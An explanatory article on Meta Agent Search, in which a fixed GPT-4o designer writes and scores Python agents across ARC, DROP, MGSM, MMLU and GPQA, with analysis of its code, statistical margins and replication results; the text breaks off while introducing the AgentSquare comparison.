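# Meta Agent Search: designing better AI agents with a designer that does not change

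## Agents built from language models and the idea of automating their design

Meta Agent Search is an algorithm in which one AI system designs others. A language model writes the code of a small question-answering program, the algorithm tests the program and stores it with its score, and the model then writes another after being shown the earlier ones. Hu, Lu and Clune introduced the algorithm in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), which appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They reported that the programs it found beat designs by human researchers on puzzles, mathematics and reading tests. The designer's weights, instructions and procedure stayed the same in every round.

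### Models, agents and scaffolds

A foundation model is a large pretrained model. Here the term always means a language model such as GPT-4o, which takes in text and returns text. Its output depends heavily on the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt included a sample question with only its final answer. After the sample answer was changed to include its reasoning, the same model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

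An agent wraps the model in a program. Hu and colleagues print one example, a short piece of Python that first calls the model with the question and an instruction to think step by step. It then calls the model again with the question, the reasoning and the answer, and asks for criticism and a verdict on whether the answer is correct. If the verdict is "True", the program returns the answer. Otherwise it adds the criticism to the prompt and asks for a new attempt, up to five times. If the first answer to the apple question were 27, the criticism might be that only 3 apples were left after lunch, and the next call might return 9.

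The loop, the two prompts and the stopping rule are part of the agent's scaffold, which is everything except the model's weights: its prompts, code, tools and order of steps. A scaffold can use more computation on a question, use one model call to check the output of another, or run code and return the result to the model. It can supply a fact that the model never learned only if one of its tools can fetch it.

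An agent's executor model is the model it calls to answer questions. In the original experiments, this was usually GPT-3.5, to keep costs down, while GPT-4o designed the agents. Both models are old by 2026 standards.

Hu and colleagues note that the field had not settled on a definition of "agent". They use the word for systems that call foundation models as modules in a workflow and solve tasks by planning, using tools and working through several steps. But every task in their experiments is a single question with a single answer, and none of the agents browses the web or works for hours on a project.

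### The hand-designed agents

For comparison, Hu and colleagues rebuilt seven published designs in their own framework. They call these agents "state-of-the-art", by which they mean that the designs exemplify important advances and common practice, not necessarily that they had the top scores on the benchmarks.

In chain-of-thought, the simplest of them, the prompt tells the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. Wei and colleagues originally did this with eight worked examples, and found that it helped only very large models, of around 100 billion parameters. To test whether the extra output alone explained the gain, they had the model print a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and it did about as well as it had with no reasoning.

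Self-consistency runs chain-of-thought several times and takes the most common answer, on the theory that correct reasoning leads to the same answer more often than mistaken reasoning does. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 answers per question and raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The version in the comparison samples five answers, then takes a vote or asks the model to choose one. It needs much less computation than the original and is probably less accurate.

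Self-Refine is the draft, criticise and revise loop from the apple example. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) measured an average improvement of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. The exception was mathematics, where GPT-4 moved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The criticism was the weak step, because ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. When an outside source could identify wrong answers, the gain on mathematics rose above 5 points.

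In LLM Debate, several copies of a model answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) used three copies and two rounds. Accuracy on arithmetic problems was 81.8% with debate, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote without debate. Hu and colleagues also ran two rounds and gave each copy a role, such as physics expert or chemistry expert.

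The Quality-Diversity agent prompts the model for answers that differ from its earlier ones, repeats this for three rounds and combines the results. It is a much reduced form of *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024), a system by the same three researchers for exploring games and puzzles. That system keeps an archive of situations reached so far. A language model picks the most promising one to return to and decides whether each new situation is "interestingly new" and worth keeping. Meta Agent Search also keeps an archive and prompts for interesting novelty, but it archives agents instead of situations.

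Hu and colleagues used these five agents on every benchmark. On four of the five benchmarks, they added two more agents because those questions require strong reasoning.

Step-back Abstraction has the model state the general principle behind a question before it answers. In one example from *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023), the question is what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas when its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold. A model that first recalls the ideal gas law only has to put in the numbers to find that the pressure falls to a quarter. The technique raised the accuracy of PaLM-2L, a later Google model, from 66.4% to 73.2% on high-school physics questions.

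Role Assignment has the model choose a role from a fixed list and then answer in that role. It derives from *ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which had GPT-3.5 write a detailed expert identity for each request and answer under it. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the expert answers 48.5% of the time and the ordinary ones 23% of the time. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, which may have swayed the judge. A replication, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), instead measured accuracy on reasoning benchmarks and found an average gain of 1%, too small to distinguish from chance (p = .21), so Role Assignment is an easy method to beat on questions with a right answer.

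The last comparison is with an automated method, prompt optimisation, which keeps the workflow fixed and searches for better wording. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) describes OPRO, in which a language model reads a list of earlier prompts with their scores and proposes new ones. The method scores the new prompts, adds them to the list and repeats. Its best prompts beat human-written ones by up to 8% on GSM8K and by up to 50% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. OPRO is a more important comparison than the hand-designed agents because, like Meta Agent Search, it improves its output by proposing candidates and scoring them. If Meta Agent Search beats it, that is some evidence that searching over whole programs is worthwhile.

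### The benchmarks

Hu and colleagues ran a separate search on each of five benchmarks. The examples below come from the task descriptions they gave to the meta agent, which writes the other agents.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | Working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid | Fold the right half of a grid over the left half |
| DROP | Reading a passage and counting, comparing or calculating from it | Which two nationalities in Bahrain had equal numbers? |
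| MGSM | Grade-school mathematics in several languages | A question in Japanese about the number of pets in a neighbourhood |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions across the sciences, social sciences and humanities | Which northern constellation is shaped like a W? |
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | How far apart must two short-lived energy levels be to tell them apart? |

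The score is the percentage of correct answers, except on DROP, which uses an F1 score that gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer. For ARC, Hu and colleagues used only puzzles from the easy public training set with grids of at most 5 × 5 cells, because the full benchmark was too hard for the models of the time. An agent writes code for the puzzle's rule instead of drawing the answer grid itself, and the framework lets it run that code on the example grids to check whether the rule holds. ARC is therefore the only one of the five benchmarks where an agent gets the kind of outside error signal that Self-Refine lacked in mathematics.

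### Agent design as a search problem

Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) is Hu and colleagues' name for the general problem of having a machine design agents. They treat it as optimisation and split it into a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function.

A method's search space is the set of agents it can represent. PromptBreeder, an earlier method, rewrites only the text of prompts, so it cannot find an agent with a different workflow, however long it runs. Other methods represent an agent as a graph or network of model calls and vary the connections between them.

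The evaluation function gives each candidate a score. In Meta Agent Search, this score measures only performance on a set of validation questions, though it could also reflect cost, speed or safety. An agent that calls its executor model forty times therefore scores the same as one that calls it twice if they perform equally well.

With $S$ for the search space and $E$ for the evaluation function, the goal is an agent

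$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in S} E(a).$$

The search algorithm chooses which members of $S$ to try, since nobody can try them all. It has to balance improving designs that already work against trying different ones, or the search gets stuck on the first decent design. Some earlier methods search with reinforcement learning, and others have a language model propose one candidate after another.

Meta Agent Search is similar to OPRO. In both, a language model reads earlier candidates and their benchmark scores, then proposes a new one. The main difference is the search space, which consists of prompts in OPRO and whole programs in Meta Agent Search.

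### Why search over code

Hu and colleagues' main reason for searching over code is its expressive power. Python, like most programming languages, is Turing complete, so a Python program can carry out any computation that a computer can. A search over Python code could therefore in principle reach any agent, with any mix of prompts, tools and workflow. That does not mean a search will find a particular agent in practice. The published searches ran for 25 or 30 rounds each.

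Their practical reasons for using code are stronger. Language models are trained on a lot of code and write it well, whereas a custom graph notation would be new to them. In their ICLR slides for *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2025) add that the model has prior knowledge of agents. Code lets a search build on existing software, such as the agent framework LangChain. People can also read code, which makes it easier to debug a discovered agent and check it for harmful behaviour.

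The paper argues from the history of machine learning that hand-made parts of systems tend to give way to learned ones as computing power and data grow. In computer vision, researchers once designed image features by hand, such as the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). Convolutional neural networks, which learn their features from data, replaced them. Later, automated search produced better network architectures than human designers had, and learned loss functions outperformed most hand-designed ones for aligning language models. In 2024, agents looked like the next candidate because researchers were inventing building blocks one at a time and combining them by hand for each application. Hu and colleagues expect automation to save that labour and suggest it may be the fastest route to powerful agents.

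The precedents make this plausible but do not prove it. A convolutional network learns its features from a very large number of images, whereas Meta Agent Search learns in a weaker sense. It tries a few dozen programs, normally starts from the hand-designed agents described above, and relies on a model trained on the human literature on the subject. Consistent with the same history, further training of the models could also make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary, whether people or programs wrote them.

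### Two open questions

The meta agent is a program that calls a language model, so it is also an agent under the paper's definition, and someone could use the search to redesign it. Hu and colleagues propose this as future work and call it "higher-order ADAS". In their experiments they kept the meta agent fixed, and only the archive it reads grew from round to round. Recursive self-improvement is, roughly, a process in which the gains of one round change what produces the gains of the next. A fixed designer with a growing archive does not clearly qualify, because that depends on whether the archive makes the designer any better at designing.

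Hu and colleagues report that the discovered agents kept their lead on other models and in other subjects, which they call surprising. Each search selected programs that scored well with one executor model on one benchmark, so the scores might have depended on the quirks of GPT-3.5 or the format of the questions. If the result holds, a search on a cheap model could yield designs that remain useful on better ones. Otherwise, each new model and subject would need its own search.

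## How Meta Agent Search writes and tests new agents

Hu and colleagues ran Meta Agent Search for 25 rounds on ARC and 30 on each of the other benchmarks. Each round adds one agent to the archive.

### One round of the search

Before the first round, the algorithm seeds the archive with the hand-designed agents and their scores. The meta agent can build on these designs and use them as examples of working code. Seeding is optional, and Hu and colleagues ran some searches from an empty archive for comparison.

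Every round starts with one long prompt that gives the model the role of an expert machine-learning researcher designing an agent for a particular benchmark. The prompt describes the benchmark with a sample question, then provides the code of a small software framework, instructions on the format of the reply, and the archive. It ends with the task, which is to maximise the score by proposing "interestingly new agents". The model is told to look for lessons and "stepping stones" in the archived agents, take ideas from papers on agents or from other fields, and think outside the box (the last instruction is in capitals).

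The model that proposes an agent also judges whether it is interestingly new, and the algorithm does not measure this separately. Hu and colleagues take this approach from earlier work on open-ended search, including Intelligent Go-Explore.

The model's reply has three fields. In "thought", the model explains what would be interesting to try and why, describes the overall idea and lists the implementation steps. It then names the agent in "name" and writes a complete Python function in "code". Because the model writes the explanation first, it has a plan to follow when it writes the code, much as chain-of-thought has a model reason before it answers.

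The prompt also lists examples of wrong implementations. Hu and colleagues collected common mistakes that the meta agent might make, and found that showing them to the model improved its code. So besides the seeded agents, people also gave the designer debugging advice specific to this framework.

The model then reviews its proposal in two rounds of self-reflection. In the first, it compares the proposal with the archive and decides whether it is really different. If it isn't, the model may drop the design and propose another. It also looks for mistakes in the code and for improvements that don't change the overall design. The instructions forbid words like "new" or "improved" in the agent's name. In the second round, the model goes through the list of wrong implementations again and corrects the code, keeping the same idea and name.

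The algorithm then runs the agent on validation questions, which are separate from the test questions used for the published scores. ARC had 20 validation questions and 60 test questions, GPQA had 32 and 166, and the other three benchmarks each had 128 and 800. On ARC and GPQA, Hu and colleagues ran each agent five times per question because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

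These are small samples. If an agent would get half of all MGSM questions right, its score on 128 of them would typically be off by about 4 percentage points. Running 20 ARC questions five times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't make the questions more representative. So when two archived agents score a few points apart, the meta agent can't determine whether one is actually better.

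If the code crashes, the algorithm sends the error message back to the meta agent, which has to debug the program without changing the idea behind it. This can happen up to five times. An agent that runs but answers badly goes into the archive unrepaired, with its low score, and stays there because the algorithm never removes agents.

The score is also the only information the meta agent receives from the evaluation. For example, it receives the fact that an agent got 40% of the questions right, but not which questions the agent got wrong or what the critics inside the agent wrote. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this discards a lot of information, and suggest giving the meta agent the detailed logs in future work.

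Running model-written code carries some risk, so Hu and colleagues ran all of it in isolated containers and inspected it by hand. They warn users in the README of their public repository that the code is untrusted. They consider overtly malicious code highly unlikely with the models they used, but note that a model could still write something destructive because of limited ability or poor alignment.

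### The framework and the "forward" function

A program that calls a language model needs routine code to send the request, wait and retry after exceeding the provider's rate limit, and turn the reply into data the rest of the program can use. Hu and colleagues wrote this code once, in a framework of under 100 lines excluding comments, because having the meta agent write it from scratch every time would be inefficient and add more places for errors. The meta agent only has to write a function named "forward", which takes a question and returns an answer. They compare this approach to FunSearch, an earlier system for mathematical discovery in which a language model also writes programs.

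The framework has two main building blocks. The first is a record called Info, which holds a piece of text, its name, its author and the number of the attempt it belongs to. A question, a draft answer and a critic's comment are all Info records.

The second, FM_Module, stands for one kind of call to the executor model. Its settings include a list of the outputs it should return, a name, a role and a temperature, which controls how random the model's text is. When the agent calls a module, it passes a list of Info records and an instruction, and the module builds the prompt. The prompt starts with a sentence stating the role, which is "You are a helpful assistant" by default. The module then adds the required output format, prints each record under a heading with its name and author, and puts the instruction at the end. The default model is GPT-3.5.

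This makes it easy to combine model calls. An agent can have one module criticise another's draft just by including the draft in the list of records it passes to the critic.

The Multi-Step Peer Review Agent, one of the agents that the meta agent wrote, shows what a short "forward" function can do. Four modules, with the roles of physics expert, chemistry expert, biology expert and science generalist, each answer the question. Four critics with the same roles then each review the answers from the other three roles, which makes twelve reviews. The four modules use the reviews to revise their answers, and a last module reads the revised answers and chooses the final answer. The agent therefore makes 4 + 12 + 4 + 1 = 21 calls for every question, however easy. The critics also judge whether each answer is correct, but the code doesn't use these judgments, so the agent can't stop early as Self-Refine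 does.

For ARC, the framework also includes a tool that checks a program against the example grids and another that runs a program on the test grid to produce the final answer. The only other difference between benchmarks was the task description in the prompt. According to Hu and colleagues, someone who wants to apply the search to a new subject has to edit the function that scores an agent, the description of the subject and, if needed, the basic tools.

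The framework probably steers the search, although a Python function could in principle do almost anything. The meta agent is given a toolkit of prompted modules with roles, and a seeded archive of agents that draft, criticise, debate and vote. Many of the agents it writes are more elaborate versions of these. A reviewer on the blog emptysqua.re remarks on how human the designs look, with their peer reviews, editorial boards and committees of specialists. GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of text about how people organise such work, which may have pushed the search in the same direction.

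### What stays fixed and what changes

The process can be written down compactly. Let $M$ be the meta agent and $A_t$ the archive after $t$ rounds, so that $A_0$ is the archive at the start. A language model's output is partly random, which means that the same archive can lead to different agents, and $M(A_t)$ therefore stands for a probability distribution over programs. In one round, the algorithm draws a new agent, scores it and adds it to the archive:

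$$a_{t+1} \sim M(A_t), \qquad A_{t+1} = A_t \cup \{(a_{t+1}, \hat{E}(a_{t+1}))\}.$$

Here $\hat{E}$ is the agent's score on the validation questions, which estimates its true performance $E$. $M$ covers everything from reading the archive to delivering a program that runs, including the two reflections and any repairs.

$M$ has no subscript because the designer stays the same in every round, whereas a designer that could rewrite itself would have to be written $M_t$. If someone emptied the archive after round 30 and the search continued, the next agent would come from the same distribution as the first agent of a search without seeds, because everything the search had accumulated was in the archive.

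| Part of the system | During a search |
|---|---|
| Weights of the meta agent's model (GPT-4o) | Fixed |
| Weights of the executor model (GPT-3.5) | Fixed |
| Instructions in the prompt, including the list of wrong implementations | Fixed |
| Description of the benchmark | Fixed, but different for each benchmark |
| Framework and tools | Fixed |
| Two reflection steps and up to five repairs | Fixed |
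| Validation questions and scoring method | Fixed |
| Archive of agents and scores | Grows by one agent per round |

GPT-4o's weights stay the same during a search, but its prompt changes because it includes the archive. Any learning is therefore in-context learning, which means the model behaves differently because of what is in its prompt.

Meta Agent Search puts the archive in the prompt and lets the model choose which agents to build on. The model may improve the best agent so far, combine two mediocre ones or ignore them all. Evolutionary algorithms usually pick high-scoring candidates as parents and alter or combine them, but Meta Agent Search has no rule for selecting agents. The prompt instructs the model to seek both high scores and novelty but doesn't specify how to weigh them. Hu and colleagues describe their search algorithm as relatively simple and suggest that later versions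 could balance these two goals more carefully.

Meta Agent Search also has no mathematical way to estimate which change to an agent would raise its score. A method that represents an agent as a graph with adjustable connections can make that estimate, as the reviewer at emptysqua.re points out. Because Meta Agent Search searches over programs instead, it relies on GPT-4o to propose what to try next, so the quality of the search depends heavily on GPT-4o's existing knowledge of agent design.

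### The code of the best ARC agent

Hu and colleagues print the full code of the best agent from the ARC search, which the meta agent named the "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent". This agent works through each puzzle in five steps.

First, five modules each write a Python program meant to apply the puzzle's rule. They run at a fairly high temperature, 0.8, so the programs are likely to differ. The agent runs each program on the example grids and keeps those that get at least one example right.

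Next, a module gives what the code terms "human-like" feedback on each remaining program. Its instruction mentions common mistakes, heuristic corrections and best practices.

In the third step, three expert critics review each program. Their names are Efficiency Expert, Readability Expert and Simplicity Expert.

The agent then combines the test results and the comments into one text, which a module uses to improve the program. It does this three times for each program and runs each new version on the example grids. It does not rerun the critics on the new versions, so by the second and third attempts their comments may be about code that is no longer there.

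Finally, the agent ranks the programs by how many examples they get right and passes the top three and their test results to a last module. This module writes the final program, which the agent runs on the test grid to get the answer.

The number of model calls depends on how many of the five programs pass the first check:

| Step | Calls per remaining program | Calls if all five remain |
|---|---|---|
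| Write five programs | – | 5 |
| Human-like feedback | 1 | 5 |
| Expert critics | 3 | 15 |
| Refinements | 3 | 15 |
| Final decision | – | 1 |
| **Total** | **7, plus 6 in any case** | **41** |

With $s$ programs remaining, the agent makes $6 + 7s$ calls, which is at most 41. It makes 20 if two programs remain and six if none do. With none remaining, the last module has to write a program from the puzzle alone, even though its instruction refers to "all the above solutions". Chain-of-thought makes one call per question, and Self-Refine, with its limit of five revisions, makes at most eleven.

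Writing this agent took three to eight calls to GPT-4o, depending on the number of repairs. Testing it on the 20 validation questions, five times each, could take up to 4,100 calls to GPT-3.5. Hu and colleagues also ran every discovered agent five times on the 60 test questions, which could add another 12,300. A full search cost about $500 on ARC and about $300 on each of the other benchmarks, mostly for GPT-3.5 calls.

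Some details of the code look odd. The agent accepts a refined program if it gets at least one example right, without comparing it with the version it replaces, so a program that solves a single example can replace one that solved them all. The agent also keeps refining a program that already solves every example. It never checks the last module's program on the example grids, although it has a tool for this and used it on all the earlier programs.

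### Where the description and the code differ

The agent's name refers to "structured feedback". In the code, one line produces it:

`structured_feedback = ' '.join(set(combined_feedback.split()))`

This line splits the feedback into words, puts them in a set and joins them up again. According to a comment in the code, the purpose is to avoid redundancy. But a Python set keeps only one copy of each item and has no fixed order, so the critics' sentences become a jumble of distinct words. If the feedback was "Example 1 passes. Example 2 fails.", the refining module would get the words "Example", "1", "passes.", "2" and "fails." in arbitrary order. It would get the same words if example 2 had passed and example 1 had failed. Most of what the critics wrote is lost, although single words such as "rotate" or "border" might still be useful hints, and the module also receives the puzzle and the current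 program.

The expert critics are also set up incorrectly. In the framework, a module's second setting is its name and its third is its role, which goes into the opening sentence of the prompt. The printed code enters "Efficiency Expert" and the other two titles as names, so all three critics would run with the default role of helpful assistant and the same instruction. The agent stores comments by role, so each critic's comments overwrite the previous critic's, and only the last set reaches the refinement step. With five programs, the agent would make 15 expert calls and discard the results of 10. The meta agent was able to use the feature properly, since the Multi-Step Peer Review Agent sets its roles correctly.

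The printed code can't be exactly what ran, because one line would crash the program. It tries to create the final module by calling the refinement module with a temperature setting that the refinement module doesn't accept. Hu and colleagues mention that they renamed some variables for the appendix, which may have caused this error, but renaming would less easily explain the misplaced roles or the set of words. The listing is good evidence of how the agent was meant to work, but somewhat weaker evidence of the exact program that produced its score.

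Even with working roles, it is unclear why the experts would help. ARC only checks whether the output grid is right, so the program's efficiency and readability are irrelevant, as the reviewer at emptysqua.re points out. The reviewer suggests that the Simplicity Expert might be an exception, because a simpler rule may be less likely to fit the examples by accident and fail on the test grid. GPT-4o may have added the experts because its training rewarded good coding practice. The reviewer wants someone to remove the experts one at a time and measure the difference. Without such a test, the agent's success more plausibly comes from writing several programs and checking them against the examples, which gives it reliable information about its errors.

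Two other printed agents also do less than their names suggest. The Divide and Conquer Agent splits a question into smaller problems and assigns them to experts by their position in the list, although according to a comment in the code each goes to a "specialized expert". The first problem goes to the physics expert and the second to the chemistry expert, whatever the problems are about, and neither expert sees the original question.

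The Verified Multimodal Agent, from the MGSM search, creates a "visual representation" of a mathematics problem, has a second module check it and passes the result to a third module to solve. The representation is text, because the framework's modules return only text, whereas "multimodal" normally describes systems that also handle images or sound. The technique is closer to chain-of-thought than to vision, though describing a diagram of the problem in words may well help a model solve it.

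The search has few ways to catch such mismatches between an agent's description and its code. In the first reflection, the meta agent, GPT-4o, has to check that the code does what it is supposed to do, and it evidently missed some cases. After that, the algorithm reacts only to crashes. A program that scrambles its feedback runs without error and receives a score, which may be high for reasons that have little to do with the description.

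## What the discovered agents scored, and against which comparisons

On all five benchmarks, the best agent from Meta Agent Search scored higher than every hand-designed agent. Its lead was about 14 points in reading and mathematics and between 3 and 6 points on the other three. The two large leads are too big to be due to chance, but the discovered agents may have made many more model calls than the hand-designed ones. The small leads are much less certain. Two groups that ran the search as a comparison for their own methods got weak results.

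### The published scores

Hu and colleagues ran the discovered and the hand-designed agents on GPT-3.5 in the same framework, so a difference in score reflects the scaffold, not the model.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Best hand-designed agent | OPRO | Meta Agent Search | Lead over hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 60, five runs each | 8.0 ± 3.2 (self-consistency) | not run | 13.7 ± 3.9 | 5.7 ± 5.0 |
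| DROP | 800 | 65.8 ± 0.9 (Role Assignment) | 69.1 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 13.6 ± 1.2 |
| MGSM | 800 | 39.0 ± 3.4 (LLM Debate) | 30.6 ± 3.2 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 14.4 ± 4.9 |
| MMLU | 800 | 65.9 ± 3.2 (self-consistency) | 67.6 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 3.7 ± 4.5 |
| GPQA | 166, five runs each | 31.6 ± 3.2 (Self-Refine) | 32.9 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 3.0 ± 4.5 |

Scores are percentages, except for the F1 scores on DROP. The figure after ± gives the 95% confidence interval. The last column combines the two agents' published intervals, assuming independent errors, so the margin on the MGSM lead is $\sqrt{3.5^2 + 3.4^2} \approx 4.9$ points.

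On DROP and MGSM, the discovered agent's interval is far above its best rival's. On MMLU and GPQA, the intervals overlap and the lead is smaller than its margin of error, so scores like these would not be very surprising even if the discovered agents were no better.

The ARC result is borderline, because the intervals overlap slightly but the lead just exceeds its margin of error. The discovered agent got about 41 of 300 attempts right, and self-consistency got about 24. Those attempts cover only 60 different puzzles, but the published interval of ±3.9 is roughly what 300 different puzzles would give, so it understates the uncertainty about how the agent would do on new puzzles. If the agent always solved or always failed a given puzzle, repeated runs would add no information and the interval would be $\sqrt{5}$ times as wide, or about ±8.7. The right figure is somewhere between the two.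 GPQA has the same problem, with 830 attempts at 166 questions.

However, all the agents answered the same questions, so comparing their results question by question might narrow the uncertainty about the leads. Hu and colleagues publish only a separate interval for each agent.

The DROP intervals look too narrow. If most answers are either right or wrong, 800 of them would normally give a margin of about 3 points, not 0.8. The 13.6-point lead would still be clear with the wider margin.

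Hu and colleagues suggest that the gains differ so much between subjects because GPT-3.5 doesn't know enough to answer many of the MMLU and GPQA questions, which limits what a better scaffold can do. In reading and mathematics the model has the knowledge it needs, and its errors may mostly be hallucinations or calculation mistakes, which a good workflow can catch. They expect the limit to matter less as models improve. The GPQA scores fit this explanation. Guessing among four options gives 25%, chain-of-thought scored 29.2%, and the best discovered agent scored only about 5 points higher. Hu and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly, for example by checking whether wrong answers came from missing facts or faulty reasoning.

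Part of the DROP gain may come from shorter answers. The F1 score penalises extra words, so an agent that answers "Pakistanis and Filipinos" scores higher than one that gives the same answer in a full sentence. This is hard to check because the paper's appendix includes no agent from the DROP search.

OPRO, which optimises prompts without changing the workflow, beat every hand-designed agent on DROP, MMLU and GPQA. It trailed Meta Agent Search by 2.0 points on MMLU and 1.7 on GPQA, well within the margin of error. But better prompts hardly helped with mathematics. OPRO scored 30.6% on MGSM, compared with 28.0% for chain-of-thought and 39.0% for LLM Debate. Meta Agent Search scored 53.4%, which is the paper's best evidence for searching over whole programs, because a score that high seems to require a different workflow and not just a better prompt.

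### Unequal numbers of model calls

The experiments hold the executor model fixed but not the number of times an agent may call it. Role Assignment makes two calls per question and self-consistency makes five, plus one more if a model picks the final answer. The best ARC agent makes up to 41, about seven or eight times as many as self-consistency, the highest-scoring baseline. Some discovered agents make far fewer calls, such as the Verified Multimodal Agent from the MGSM search, which makes only three. But the search didn't reward the meta agent for designing agents that make fewer calls, and Hu and colleagues don't report how many calls the agents in their main results made.

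Extra calls can raise a score without clever design, as they did for self-consistency in its original study, but they don't always help. On MGSM, self-consistency with five samples scored 28.2%, almost the same as chain-of-thought with one. Self-Refine scored 27.5% and Quality-Diversity 23.8%, although both make more calls than chain-of-thought. LLM Debate, where copies of the model receive one another's answers, scored 39.0%. On this benchmark, how the calls are used seems to matter more than how many there are, and extra calls alone are unlikely to explain the discovered agent's 53.4%.

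On ARC the concern is more serious, because agents can check their programs on the example grids, so every extra attempt is another chance to find one that works on them. Hu and colleagues didn't include a natural control: an agent that writes 40 programs independently, runs them all on the examples and submits the one that gets the most right. If this simple agent matched 13.7%, the simulated human feedback and the expert critics would be adding nothing.

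### Choosing the best of 25 agents

Hu and colleagues picked the three ARC agents from the search with the highest test accuracy. Agents chosen this way are likely to be good, but they are also likely to have been lucky on the test puzzles, so their scores tend to overstate their ability.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that all 25 agents have the same true accuracy $\mu$ and that each measured score $X_i$ has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 points. This is about right for the best ARC agent, since its interval of ±3.9 is 1.96 standard deviations wide on each side. The largest of 25 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so

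$$E\left[\max_i X_i\right] \approx \mu + 1.97\,\sigma \approx \mu + 4.$$

If 25 agents each had a true accuracy of just under 10%, the best of them would typically score 13.7%, about 4 points above its true accuracy. Its true lead over self-consistency, which scored 8.0%, would then be under 2 points instead of 5.7.

The real effect is probably smaller. The agents are not equally good, and the more they differ, the more often the winner comes first because of its design. If their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the expected overstatement falls to

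$$1.97\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}},$$

which is about 2.8 points for $\tau = 2$ and 1.8 points for $\tau = 4$. The errors aren't independent either. All the agents tried the same puzzles with the same model, so an easy set of puzzles would have raised all their scores together, including those of the hand-designed agents. Only the luck that differs between agents affects which one comes out on top.

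The best hand-designed agent's score also benefits from selection. The five hand-designed agents averaged 6.3% on ARC, and the best scored 1.7 points higher, about as much as chance would produce among five equally good agents. However, a standard deviation of 2 points may be too low, since it is calculated as if repeated attempts at one puzzle were attempts at different puzzles.

Hu and colleagues don't explain how they chose the agent whose score they report for each of the other four benchmarks. The test score doesn't have this bias if they chose the agent by validation score. If they used test accuracy, the same calculation with 30 agents gives the following figures.

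| Benchmark | Published lead | Overstatement if all agents were equally good |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| DROP | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| MGSM | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| MMLU | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| GPQA | 3.0 | 3.3 |

Selection can't explain the results on DROP and MGSM, even if the DROP figure should be closer to 3 points because of its narrow interval. It could explain nearly all of the lead on MMLU and GPQA.

The confidence intervals also leave out the variation between searches. They show how precisely a finished agent's score was measured, but a second search would produce different agents. On MGSM, a search that started from an empty archive found an agent that scored 67.5%, 14 points above the one from the seeded search. One result for each starting point is not enough to tell whether the seeds held the search back in mathematics or results simply vary a lot between searches.

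### Results when other groups ran the search

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) compared Meta Agent Search with its own method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet designed the agents and GPT-4o-mini answered the questions; both models were newer than GPT-3.5. The search ran for 30 rounds, as in most of the original experiments. The benchmarks were DROP, GSM8K, HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several passages), HumanEval and MBPP (short programming problems), and the hardest level of MATH (competition problems).

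| Benchmark | Single model call | Chain-of-thought | Meta Agent Search | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.1 | 67.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.5 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 88.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP | 71.8 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 48.6 | 48.8 | 35.4 | 56.2 |
| **Average** | **72.8** | **74.7** | **67.2** | **80.3** |

The agents from Meta Agent Search did worse than chain-of-thought on all six benchmarks and worse than a single plain call on five. This is strange because the original searches started with chain-of-thought in the archive, so a search that found nothing useful could still have returned it and averaged 74.7. To score 7.5 points lower, the re-run must have started without chain-of-thought, excluded the seeds from the final choice, or picked an agent whose validation score was misleading. The main text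 of *AFlow* doesn't specify the seeds or the rule for choosing the final agent. The result is therefore evidence that the method can fail badly, but weaker evidence of how well it performs when set up carefully.

Zhang and colleagues blame the search algorithm, arguing that the designer loses track of which changes raised the score as the list of past agents grows. Their method uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, in which each new workflow modifies an earlier one and the algorithm records whether the change helped. The designer receives that record for the workflow it is about to modify. It also receives logs of that workflow's answers alongside the correct ones, which is the kind of detail that Meta Agent Search discards.

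AFlow has other advantages that complicate the comparison. It tests each workflow five times on the validation questions and gives the designer ready-made building blocks, including one for testing code, which may explain some of the gap on the programming problems. Without the building blocks, AFlow still scored 93.1% on GSM8K.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AgentSquare*, ran a slightly adapted version of the official Meta Agent Search code on six benchmarks of a different kind, where an agent has to take many actions, such as shopping on a website, doing chores in a simulated house or planning a trip. Their own method divides an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, tool use and memory. It recombines modules from published agents and has a language model write new ones. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are for GPT-4o.

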